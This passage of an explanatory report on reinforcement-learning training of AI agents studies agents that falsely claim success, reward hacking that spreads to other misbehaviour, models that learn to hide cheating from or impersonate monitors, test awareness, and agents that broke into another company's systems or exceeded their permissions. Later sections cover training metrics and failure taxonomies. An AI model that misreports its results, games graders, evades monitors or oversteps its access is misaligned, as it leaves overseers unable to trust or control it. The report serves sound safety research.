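| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | left out |

These figures are shares of failures, and false successes made up only about 6% of all tau2-bench attempts. The AppWorld figure excludes agents that stopped without reporting a result and two agent designs that always reported success. Advani sorted the tau2-bench failures by searching the last message for certain phrases, and human reviewers agreed with about 92% of the labels they sampled.

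The rate may be low in telecom because the simulated user there can also check whether a fix worked. Only one domain has this set-up, so other differences between the domains could explain the low rate. Rates also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often inferred in its reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking.

The data do not show that RLVR causes false claims of success, because Advani observed finished models and did not follow one model through training. The AppWorld results even suggest that agents can make such claims without RLVR, because those agents used models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, which came out before *Tulu 3* gave RLVR its name.

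A guess may earn reward by turning out to be right, but falsely claiming success earns nothing from a verifier that inspects the database, because it gives a failed attempt 0 whatever the agent says. RLVR could still encourage false claims indirectly. Successful attempts tend to end with a confident report, and reinforcing those reports might make them more likely after failures too, much as training on correct functions made models call buggy ones correct. To test this, researchers would have to compare the same agent before and after RLVR and count false claims both per failure and per attempt. If failures fell from 40% to 10% of attempts while the share of failures with false claims rose from 30% to 60%, false claims would fall from 12% to 6% of attempts, even though users would notice a smaller share of the failures.

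The incentive to bluff would become direct if a developer used a language model as the verifier. Advani tested five models as judges of the tau2-bench attempts. Even the best set-up rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The judges also tended to rate honest failures as less complete than false successes, so a reward based on their ratings would favour agents that hide a failure over agents that admit it. When a simple classifier trained on word patterns flagged a tenth of the attempts for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of its flags were false alarms.

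## What else does training select for besides task success?

Each training update makes whole attempts more or less probable, including everything in them that the verifier did not check. If a coding agent also tends to flatter the user or install software without asking in its successful attempts, training can make those habits more common. Researchers use the word "trait" for any property of a model's behaviour or internal activity that they can score.

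Training can make a trait more common in three ways, even if the trait isn't part of the reward criteria. The trait may help the agent earn reward, or it may occur alongside something else that does. A trait learned on one kind of task can also appear on another, because the model uses the same weights for both.

### Ten attempts at one task

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts to repair a program, and the verifier checks only whether the repair works. In four attempts, the agent installs a package without asking permission.

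| | Repair works | Repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| Installs without asking | 3 | 1 |
| Does not | 2 | 4 |

Suppose five of ten attempts succeed, and three of the successes and one of the failures include an unauthorized installation. Under GRPO, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If the update makes each success 20% more probable and each failure 20% less probable, each success's share of the total probability rises from 10% to 12% and each failure's falls to 8%. The share of attempts with an unauthorized installation then rises from 40% to 44% (3 × 12% + 8%). It would have stayed at 40% if two successes and two failures had included the installation.

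Installing the package may be correlated with success because the package contains a tool that made the repair possible. Or perhaps the agent installs packages only after it has found the bug, and it succeeded because it found the bug. The counts are consistent with both explanations, and the training update is the same in either case. Rerunning the attempts with the installation blocked would help show which explanation is correct.

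The table omits the spread of behaviors through shared weights, because this affects tasks other than the one where the behavior was rewarded. The same agent might start installing packages without permission when asked to tidy a spreadsheet, though it was never rewarded for that there. Bluffing spread this way when training on correct functions led models to call buggy functions correct.

### Measuring the pressure on a trait

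Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they report verifying it empirically across RL pipelines and models. Arguments about why misaligned behaviour spreads have mostly been qualitative. The researchers want quantities they can compare and test, so that developers can address the cause.

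Apollo's broader judgements about how studying training can reduce AI risk are part of its own agenda, and the co-authors outside Apollo do not necessarily share them. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists two central questions: whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against such preferences will fail. A framework could accurately explain changes in traits without answering either question.

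In a separate paper, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how a trait changes in one update. Let $s$ be the trait's score in an attempt, for example 1 if the agent installed a package without asking and 0 if it did not, and let $T$ be the average score. Let $\omega$ be the attempt's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The new average is the old attempts' new scores weighted by $\omega$, so

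$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega\, s_{\text{new}}] - \mathbb{E}[s_{\text{old}}]$$

Writing $s_{\text{new}}$ as $s_{\text{old}} + \Delta s$, and using the fact that $\omega$ averages to 1, gives

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The first term, called selection, is positive if attempts with the trait gained more probability than attempts without it. In the example, the average of $\omega s$ is $(3 \times 1.2 + 0.8)/10 = 0.44$. Subtracting the product of the averages of $\omega$ and $s$, $1 \times 0.40$, leaves 0.04, the rise of four percentage points.

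The second term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same attempt when the model is updated. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, since a flattering reply is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for internal traits, because training can change how strongly the same text activates a feature inside the model. If every attempt scored 0.01 higher under the updated model, transmission would add 0.01 to the average.

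Biologists know this formula as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Soubki and colleagues also draw a comparison with animal breeding. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails.

The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the update. The ratio $\omega$ measures how much more probable an attempt became, but it doesn't separate the effect of the attempt's own reward from the effects of a KL penalty or spillover between tasks. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, and it can't forecast a training run. Their experiments mainly test whether researchers can estimate the terms accurately from a limited number of samples.

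### Three tests of the equation

The first test uses a lookup table instead of a neural network, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action has a hidden quality that determines how often it earns a reward. Some actions also have a trait that doesn't affect the reward, but which the researchers made more or less common among high-quality actions. During GRPO training, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The table stores each prompt's probabilities separately, so this could not have been caused by learning spreading from one prompt to another. The test therefore shows that training can select for a trait just because it accompanies success.

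In the second test, Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They then gave the model 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect. Estimates from the equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 on average.

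The threshold's position suggests that following hints helped the model earn reward. The example question has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. A model that can't do the sum doubles its reward by copying hints that are right half the time, and gains nothing from hints that are right 25% of the time. Soubki and colleagues still call hint-following a hitchhiker, because their definition covers any trait the reward does not explicitly target. In the narrower biological sense, a hitchhiker contributes nothing to success and spreads only through its association with something that does.

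The third test tracked 15 traits inside a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned grade-school mathematics. The traits came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Before training, five had the most positive correlation with reward, five had the most negative, and five had almost none. Over 20 updates, the positively correlated traits generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, while the rest stayed near their starting level overall. Estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

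The features levelled off after about three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving, so a correlation measured before training predicted the direction of the change better than its size. The researchers also trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, which forced the transmission term to zero. They acknowledge that this may be impractical in realistic training, so the test provides little evidence about how well the equation would work for internal traits in an ordinary run.

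### Recognizing a test

A model has evaluation awareness if it recognizes that someone is testing it. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run.

Any of the three routes could produce such a rise. Recognizing a test may help an agent work out what the grader checks, or it may accompany careful reading of the task. If researchers detect awareness by looking for remarks about testing, longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to make one. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same prompts would show whether awareness went with reward. Prompting the model to ignore the possibility of a test would help show whether awareness contributed to the reward.

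Schoen, a researcher at Apollo, thinks the concept of evaluation awareness is too narrow. He prefers "metagaming", which also covers other reasoning about how a model's behaviour will be judged. He says metagaming arises in frontier training runs.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect such models to behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the model thinks the test measures. For instance, a model that takes a blocked command for a puzzle might try to get around a restriction that it would respect when working for a customer. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

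### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

Learning to exploit one check can make a model more likely to exploit others. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes tests in which models that had learned one exploit succeeded at others and discovered new ones faster. Fine-tuning a second model on the outputs of a model that had learned to cheat also made the second model cheat more often.

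Whether reward hacking leads to other kinds of misbehaviour is more disputed. Soubki and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as evidence that it does. They also cite an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it misbehave broadly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then recommended theft and violence as ways to make money. The researchers taught the bad behaviour directly, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about agents that discover a trick while pursuing a reward.

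A later experiment found a limit to the spread. According to Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on benchmarks in dozens of examples. It did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

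This result matters for safety testing because a test without a visible grader would have missed the problem. It is less informative about how often ordinary training causes the problem, since the researchers chose the environments because they were flawed.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* offers a way to think about the difference between narrow and broad spread. In this model, a pattern of thought becomes more common to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, though the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was before training. If every training task has a grader, "cheat when there is a grader" and "cheat whenever possible" earn the same reward, so the result depends on which was more likely before training and how the updates generalize.

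The theoretical post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to consider why training might favor a general interest in reward over tricks that work on only one task. Suppose an agent trains on 100 tasks. Knowing a flaw in one test suite helps on one task, while looking for whatever the grader checks could help on all 100. If an update on one task also strengthens this general habit on the others, the habit gets far more reinforcement than any single trick. It may also improve faster, because an agent that reasons about reward can find new ways to earn it.

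Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness in realistic situations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the training improved results on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training only on health scenarios also improved results outside health. This supports the idea that updates spread between subjects, but because the study rewarded the traits directly, it provides no evidence that rewarding task success alone would produce them.

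Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, try to contain what a model learns from reward hacks. When a monitor detects a hack, their method, GRAFT, confines the resulting update to a small set of added parameters, which the developer removes after training. Removing them can also prevent hacks that the monitor could not detect, possibly because detected and undetected hacks rely on much of the same learning, so both end up in the added parameters. Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors.

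### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Developers often read an agent's written reasoning to find out what it is doing. A reward based only on the outcome does not directly favor readable or accurate reasoning, so whether training preserves these qualities depends on whether they help the agent succeed or happen to correlate with success.

Reasoning can be fluent and still inaccurate. The search agent that misreported its documents about a country singer did so in readable sentences, while one of the mathematics attempts that Xue and colleagues report ended in nonsense. Checking that the text is ordinary English therefore tests whether it is readable, not whether it is accurate.

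Adding a monitor to the reward puts direct pressure on the model to leave cheating out of its reasoning. Suppose that six of ten attempts pass the tests, two honestly and four by cheating. Three of the cheating attempts state the plan in their reasoning, and the monitor reduces their reward to zero. The fourth doesn't mention it and keeps its reward. Three attempts now have a reward of 1 and seven have 0, so the silent cheating attempt gets an advantage of +1.53 and the three open ones get −0.65 each. The update encourages silent cheating and discourages open cheating, even though nobody intended to reward concealment.

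Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained against a monitor learned hacks too subtle for it to catch, impersonated it, or used their tools to get around it. A monitor that works early in training may therefore fail later. The same problem affects Soubki and colleagues' suggestion to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an attempt shows an unwanted trait. The penalty depends on what the scoring program detects, so an agent can avoid it by losing the trait or by hiding it.

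Soubki and colleagues also propose tracking internal features in case the written reasoning becomes unreliable. A developer who had found a direction in the model's activity that reliably signalled misbehaviour could monitor it throughout training. But training may change how the model represents misbehaviour, so the developer would have to check periodically that the direction still signalled it.

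### Agents that exceed their permissions

An agent exceeds its authorized scope when it does something its task or permissions do not allow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This finding does not establish which part of their training, if any, produced that apparent aim.

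Other writers do connect the incident with training. Hu and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report on it as a case of reward hacking causing real-world harm. Astral Codex Ten says the incident drew attention to training tasks that were malformed or impossible and seemed mainly to teach models to cheat. The Hacker Opus experiment makes this explanation more plausible, because Qi and colleagues changed the training and then saw hacking in a simulation of the same conditions. But they used a different company's model, so the experiment can't show why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did.

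OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Because a result like this describes one version of a model, attributing the behaviour to reinforcement learning would require comparing versions from before and after that training on the same tasks with the same permissions.

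OpenAI has since tested GPT-6.2 for related failures, including bypassing explicit denials, attacking systems outside its task, taking destructive actions, and carrying out unauthorized requests from other agents. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, though this is one user's impression. Neither source identifies what caused the behavior it describes.

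OpenAI comes closer to studying the cause by tracking signs of misalignment across training steps to investigate how training contributes to worrying behaviour. Counting these signs can show when a behaviour became more common, but the agent may also have gained more opportunities for it. At training step 10, an agent may fail before it reaches a locked file that it would delete at step 500. Giving both versions the same half-finished task, with the file already in view, would separate a greater willingness to delete the file from a greater ability to reach it.

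## Which signals give warning during training, and which mislead?

Most of the metrics that developers log at every training step can change for several reasons, and they can change as much in a successful run as in a failing one. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent with the open-source harness OpenHands. During the run, the average attempt grew from 43,500 tokens to 90,900, and the share of prompts with no learning signal rose from 44.7% to 51.4%. Either change could be a sign of trouble, but the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to a peak of 70.4%.

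Another of their runs, with an older model, collapsed within 29 steps. To diagnose the collapse, one has to know what each metric measures and what else can change it.

### Reward on training tasks and held-out tasks

Training reward is the average score the verifier gives the current batch of attempts. It shows a collapse only once the collapse is under way, and it rises during reward hacking. It also depends on which tasks are in the batch.

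Held-out reward, the score on tasks outside the training set, can expose reward hacking if its check does not share the training verifier's flaw. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose training reward held at about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward gave partial credit for answers that shared words with the correct one.

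A small held-out set can mislead too. One version of Verma's agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. The 95% margin of error around a score of 50% is about 16 points with 36 questions and about 4 points with 500. However, adding questions does not remove differences in evaluation method. Two evaluations of that version, each with 500 questions per set, gave overall scores of about 31% and 23%, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

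Software failures also lower the score. In one set of experiments, Du and colleagues scored a held-out task as zero if the harness crashed on it. Excluding those tasks changed the scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points.

### Why a loss near zero does not mean convergence

In GRPO, the loss, which is the number that training tries to minimize, does not measure the model's error on the training examples. A loss near zero therefore does not mean that the model has learned them, as it would in supervised training.

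Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. At the first update after sampling, the new and old probabilities are the same, so every ratio is 1 and each attempt contributes its advantage to the objective. The two successes contribute about +3.46 in total and the six failures about −3.46. If every attempt has equal weight, the loss is zero, but the gradient is not, because it depends on how the probability of each attempt would change, and the successes and failures contain different tokens.

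If all eight attempts fail, the loss is again zero, but this time the gradient from the rewards is zero too. A developer who looks only at the loss cannot distinguish a group with a strong signal from a group with none. Adding a KL penalty or an entropy bonus makes the loss even harder to interpret, because those terms can change the loss while the model learns nothing from the rewards.

Verma nearly stopped a healthy run for this reason. A 32-billion-parameter model was training on hard competition mathematics, and on about 70% of steps every attempt failed and both the reward and the loss were exactly zero. On the other steps, where some attempts succeeded, the average reward was 0.48 and the model was improving steadily.

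The share of prompts with zero reward variance is a better measure of whether the model has anything to learn from. Verma recommends separating the prompts that the model always solves, which call for harder tasks, from those it never solves, which call for easier ones. In the OpenHands run, the share rose because the model improved, and the always-solved prompts increased by more than the never-solved ones decreased.

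A high share of uniform groups therefore indicates a problem only in combination with other measures. If training reward is flat and most groups are uniform but held-out reward is still rising, Verma advises letting the run continue. If held-out reward is flat too, the tasks or the reward need changing. If training reward is flat but the groups still vary, the model may be improving before the reward shows it. Verma observed that this delay lasted roughly 50 to 100 steps, but warns that it may differ in other set-ups.

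### Entropy, KL divergence and gradient norm

A fall in policy entropy can show that an agent has stopped exploring. Verma suggests intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, but offers this only as a starting point. Verma also warns against comparing entropy across tasks, since it was about 0.4 to 0.5 in one family of runs and between 2.6 and 3.9 in another. Entropy stays high in template collapse, so *RAGEN-2* introduced a mutual-information measure.

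Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, combine entropy with reward. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. Entropy normally falls as an agent becomes confident in useful behaviour, so they call a fall a collapse only if the reward has also stalled. At update $u$, their rule requires

$$\bar{H}_{u-w} - \bar{H}_u \ge \delta_H \quad \text{and} \quad |\bar{a}_u - \bar{a}_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

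where $\bar{H}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the averages of entropy and answer score over the last $w$ updates, and $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ are tolerances. Both conditions must hold at several checks in a row. The answer score leaves out the bonuses and penalties for search behaviour, which could otherwise hide a stall. The paper gives no values for the window, the tolerances or the number of checks, so other developers would have to choose their own.

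When the rule detected a collapse, the researchers restored the model and optimizer state from step 20, strengthened the entropy bonus, cut the learning rate by a quarter and resumed training. Entropy eventually recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly, and the held-out score was higher than in the original continuation, reaching 42.3% at step 25. Both continuations started from the same checkpoint, so the comparison is fair. But each ran only once, and the researchers changed two settings together, so the result does not show which change helped or how reliably the rescue works.

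The rule also cannot distinguish a stuck agent from one that has solved nearly all its tasks, because entropy falls and reward levels off in both cases. A falling loss does not reliably show that the agent is improving either. In another of Tai and colleagues' runs, a teacher model guided the agent, and the loss measuring the agent's disagreement with the teacher fell along with entropy while the held-out score got worse.

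KL divergence alone does not show whether the policy has improved. Verma treats rising KL as a warning when training reward also rises but held-out reward falls, which suggests the agent is exploiting the reward. KL also depends on the strength of the KL penalty, and some developers replace the reference model during training, so later values are measured from a different model than earlier ones.

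The gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient, can jump as soon as training starts if a setting is wrong. In Verma's guide, GSPO needs a clipping range of about 0.0003 to 0.0004, and using GRPO's range of 0.2 instead produces a norm of around a million on the first step. The norm is less useful for detecting a gradual failure. In the RAGEN experiments, it spiked only during the collapse or after it. Training programs commonly cap the norm before applying the update, so developers have to log it before the cap to see a spike.

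### Response length and turns

Response length is the number of turns multiplied by the average tokens per turn, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the OpenHands run both rose, but responses grew longer mostly because the agent took more turns. Turns per attempt rose from 46.6 to 83.1, while tokens per turn rose from about 933 to 1,093.

Some of the extra steps were useful: the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. Others were wasted, as the share of held-out attempts in which the agent ran out of budget while repeating itself rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. Average length does not distinguish useful steps from wasted ones, and it also depends on the harness. With the same model and tasks in a different harness, Claude Code, the average attempt grew only from 41,000 to 51,000 tokens.

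A sudden change in the number of turns can come before a fall in reward. In a set of failed search-agent runs, Verma found that turns per attempt jumped about 15 steps before the reward fell. The agents had begun to search erratically, but the reward, measured at the end of each attempt, reflected this only later. Verma's rule of thumb is to save a checkpoint and intervene if turns per attempt exceed 1.5 times their usual level.

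### Agreement between the two engines

Low agreement between the sampling and training engines can reveal the training–inference mismatch that destabilizes training. Du and colleagues measure this agreement as the correlation between the log-probabilities that the two engines give to the same tokens, where 1 is perfect. In their three main runs, the correlation never fell below 0.989.

Software errors can sharply lower agreement between the sampling and training engines. In mixture-of-experts models, Du and colleagues record which sub-networks the sampling engine used for each token and make the training engine use the same ones. An early version of their code was off by one token, which lowered agreement to 0.75, compared with 0.995 without the technique. Checking that the feature was switched on would not have revealed the error.

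Compressing the sampling engine's weights can also cause disagreement. In one of Verma's tests, 18.6% of token ratios fell outside 0.8 to 1.2, and sampling was about 5% slower, so the compression had no benefit.

Agreement may also fall with no change in the software if the model starts to write improbable text, which mismatch affects most.

### Diagnosing a collapsed run

The run that collapsed trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 449 software tasks in OpenHands. Its held-out reward fell from 0.230 to 0.014. The table compares averages for the other metrics.

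| Gauge | First five steps | Last five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
| Turns per attempt | 18.9 | 0.96 |
| Tokens per attempt | 12,170 | 2,276 |
| Tokens per turn | 650 | 2,397 |
| Policy entropy | 0.134 | 0.230 |
| KL term in the loss | 0.0046 | 0.130 |
| Engine agreement | 0.995 | 0.970 |
| Gradient norm | 0.31 | 0.034 |

A language model wrote the first analysis of this run, and Du and colleagues checked each of its claims against the recorded attempts. Held-out reward fell along with training reward, so the decline was not a quirk of the training measurements.

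An infrastructure fault could also have caused the collapse. In a different run, held-out reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because task setup failed and only 60 of 172 attempts reached the verifier. If the evaluation counted the other 112 as failures, about 43% of the attempts it checked had passed, so most of the apparent decline had nothing to do with the agent. In the collapsed run, setup failures never exceeded 1.6% of attempts between steps 17 and 28, too few to explain the loss of reward.

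The immediate problem showed in the number of turns, which fell from 9.0 to 1.0 between steps 17 and 25. In a typical late attempt, the agent wrote its shell commands as formatted code inside ordinary text and made no tool call, so the harness had nothing to run. This explains why attempts got shorter while individual turns got longer.

A turn count of one can mean either that the agent has stopped writing valid tool calls or that the software can't recognize them. In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after one turn because the harness used an incompatible parser. The only way to distinguish the two causes is to read the attempts.

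Once the agent stopped acting, it had little chance of recovering. Nearly every group contained only failures, and at two of the last three steps all the advantages were zero. The KL penalty then dominated the update. The researchers infer from the advantages that the groups were uniform, because the data for this run did not include a count of uniform groups.

The number of turns had already halved from its starting level by step 17, where the analysis places the end of learning. The cause of the fall is unknown. Engine agreement dropped below 0.95 at step 21, eight steps before the researchers stopped the run. Du and colleagues could not determine whether the disagreement contributed to the collapse or resulted from it. The drop came too late to be the first sign, but a smaller disagreement could have done damage earlier.

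The paper's table reports agreement of 0.970, averaged over the last five steps, while its text reports 0.851, the value at step 22. Agreement must therefore have recovered while the agent remained broken, so a developer who checked only the last few steps would have seen an acceptable average.

Comparing averages from the beginning and end of the run also misses what happened to the gradient norm in between. The average fell by almost nine tenths, yet the trend fitted to all 29 steps was slightly upward, so some large values must have come in the second half of the run, before the final steps. Du and colleagues treat the trend as noise. KL divergence may also have peaked before the final steps, since the text describes a rise to 150 times its initial level and the averages imply about 28 times.

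### Warning rules on other runs

These sources offer little evidence that a warning rule works on runs other than the ones that suggested it. Verma based the turn-count rule on the failed search agents, Tai and colleagues report one rescue in the project for which they designed their rule, and Du and colleagues derived their stopping conditions from the collapsed run after it had ended. None of them tested these rules on new runs and counted false alarms and missed failures.

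The published numbers allow a rough check of these rules. In the successful OpenHands run, turns rose to 1.78 times their starting level, so Verma's rule would have raised a false alarm unless the developer kept updating the baseline. In the collapsed run, turns fell, so a rule that looks only for a rise would have missed the collapse. Entropy rose in that run, moving away from Verma's suggested floor. Tai and colleagues' rule would probably have missed the collapse as well, because it requires falling entropy and a stalled reward, and the reward fell sharply.

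Du and colleagues' threshold of 0.95 for engine agreement does somewhat better, since it would have raised no false alarms in their three successful runs. But those runs used a newer model, and we can't tell from successful runs how many failures the threshold would catch.

The table below combines these results with the experiments in earlier sections. "Early" means the signal changed before the reward or success rate clearly fell, and "late" means it changed at the same time or afterwards. "Blind" means the signal may not change when a run fails, or changes in much the same way in healthy runs. Two labels for one signal mean the answer depends on the run.

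| Gauge | Training collapse | Reward hacking | Template collapse | Diversity collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Late | Blind | Late | Blind |
| Held-out reward, one attempt per task | Late | Late, if its check is sound | Late | Blind |
| Policy entropy | Early or late | Blind | Blind | Early or blind |
| KL divergence | Late | Late or blind | Untested | Blind |
| Gradient norm | Late | Blind | Untested | Blind |
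| Response length | Late | Late or blind | Blind | Blind |
| Turns per attempt | Early | Late or blind | Untested | Blind |
| Share of prompts with zero reward variance | Early or late | Blind | Untested | Blind |
| Engine agreement | Early or late | Blind | Blind | Blind |

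## How far do researchers agree on names for these failures?

Researchers have no shared vocabulary for the ways training can damage an agent. They often use the same word for different failures, and a single failure can have several names. A developer who reads that a method prevents "collapse" therefore has to check what the researchers measured.

### The meanings of "collapse"

Researchers use "collapse" for several different failures. Deng and colleagues use it to mean that their search agents' reward fell to zero. In "entropy collapse", policy entropy falls; in "template collapse", the reasoning loses its link to the task; and in "diversity collapse", the range of solutions shrinks. Hao and colleagues' "structural collapse" is a breakdown in the syntax of tool calls. Outside reinforcement learning, "model collapse" usually means that a model got worse because it was trained on text written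 by other models.

These changes can occur separately. In the failed coding run that Du and colleagues diagnosed, the reward collapsed while policy entropy rose. In *ECHO*, entropy fell and the agents improved. Egashira and colleagues used the word for a fall in accuracy that did not lower the reward.

"Collapse" has still other meanings in work on agents that are already trained. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "minority-view collapse" among agents that criticize one another's forecasts, in which "alignment pressure suppresses correct minority signals". In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), an agent looks up the submission deadlines for a conference's eight tracks and "collapses" them by giving every track the same date.

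Broader terms can mislead too. *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, the abstract for a workshop accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), lists "templated behavior" and "diversity/reasoning collapse" as forms of "policy contraction". That term fits an agent that repeats a few phrases better than it fits template collapse, in which the wording stays varied.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses "entropy" in a second sense, to mean disorder that builds up in a system of agents, so rising entropy is the danger in that paper.

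### Changes in a policy and errors in an attempt

The names are confusing partly because two groups of researchers study different things. Those who train agents give names to changes in a policy over many updates, while evaluators name the errors they find in the logs of finished agents.

In a late attempt from Du and colleagues' failed run, the agent wrote its shell commands as ordinary text and never called a tool. An evaluator who saw only that log might record a malformed call or an unfinished task. A training researcher would compare it with the run's first attempts and conclude that the agent had lost the ability to act. Both descriptions are correct, but the evaluator's would also fit a model that had never learned to call tools.

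Evaluators' lists also differ from one another. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts errors by whether they appear in the agent's reasoning, the control of its steps, or its actions. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes four patterns found in 900 logs. One of them, fragile execution, includes both malformed tool calls and endless repetition, which training researchers treat as separate problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists 45 patterns for agents that do scientific research, arranged partly by project stage.

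*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* attributes three kinds of error found in logs to training with GRPO and the reward used with it. Its evidence is that the failures divided among the three kinds in similar proportions whatever mix of training data the agents had learned from. This makes the data mix an unlikely explanation, but showing that GRPO was responsible would also require a comparison with agents trained by another method.

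### A list for teams of agents

Several later lists of failures build on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They identified 14 kinds of failure in logs of systems where several language-model agents share a task, and grouped them into three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

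Three annotators tested the definitions on 15 logs, and the team revised the definitions between rounds. The annotators' agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators each report a certain failure in 90% of logs. They would agree on 82% of the logs by chance ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). If they agree on 90%, kappa is $0.08/0.18$, or about 0.44.

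The team settled disagreements as it went, so the 0.88 shows that people who have discussed the definitions can apply them consistently. It is weaker evidence that people new to the definitions could do the same. Agreement was 0.79 on two systems not used to build the list, and 0.77 between a language model's labels and the human labels.

Other projects have found less agreement. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) studies how well agents coordinate. Its four expert annotators scored only 0.398 for agreement on one type of failure, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people. The tasks and labels differ from MAST's, so the two figures do not show which list is better. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models given identical definitions disagreed about the detailed cause of failures. They saw only the final response and the correct answer, so some of their disagreement may come from missing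 information rather than unclear definitions.

Access to evidence seems to matter. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, a judging agent that could inspect the files an agent had produced had a recall 17.2 percentage points higher than that of a model that judged in a single call. Recall here is the share of the patterns identified by human experts that the judge also found.

MAST excludes failures caused by the limits of the underlying model, so it is poorly suited to showing what training changed. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) nevertheless applied its definitions unchanged to conversations between agents before and after training. Some failures in using information became less common after training. The frequency of system-design failures barely changed, at 88.2% of one set of conversations and 88.3% of the other. Training a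 model may not fix problems such as unclear roles. But because the category covers almost nine in ten conversations, one design problem could also have replaced another without changing the figure much.

A later version of MAST renamed its first category from "specification issues" to "system design issues", but other researchers still use the earlier name.

### Lists organized by ability and by theme

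Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, name failures after the ability an agent seems to lack. They tested models as customer-support agents on 150 tasks in a simulated online shop for computer parts, then sorted the failed attempts and derived five levels of ability from them: tool use, planning, adaptability, groundedness (keeping to the facts at hand), and common sense.

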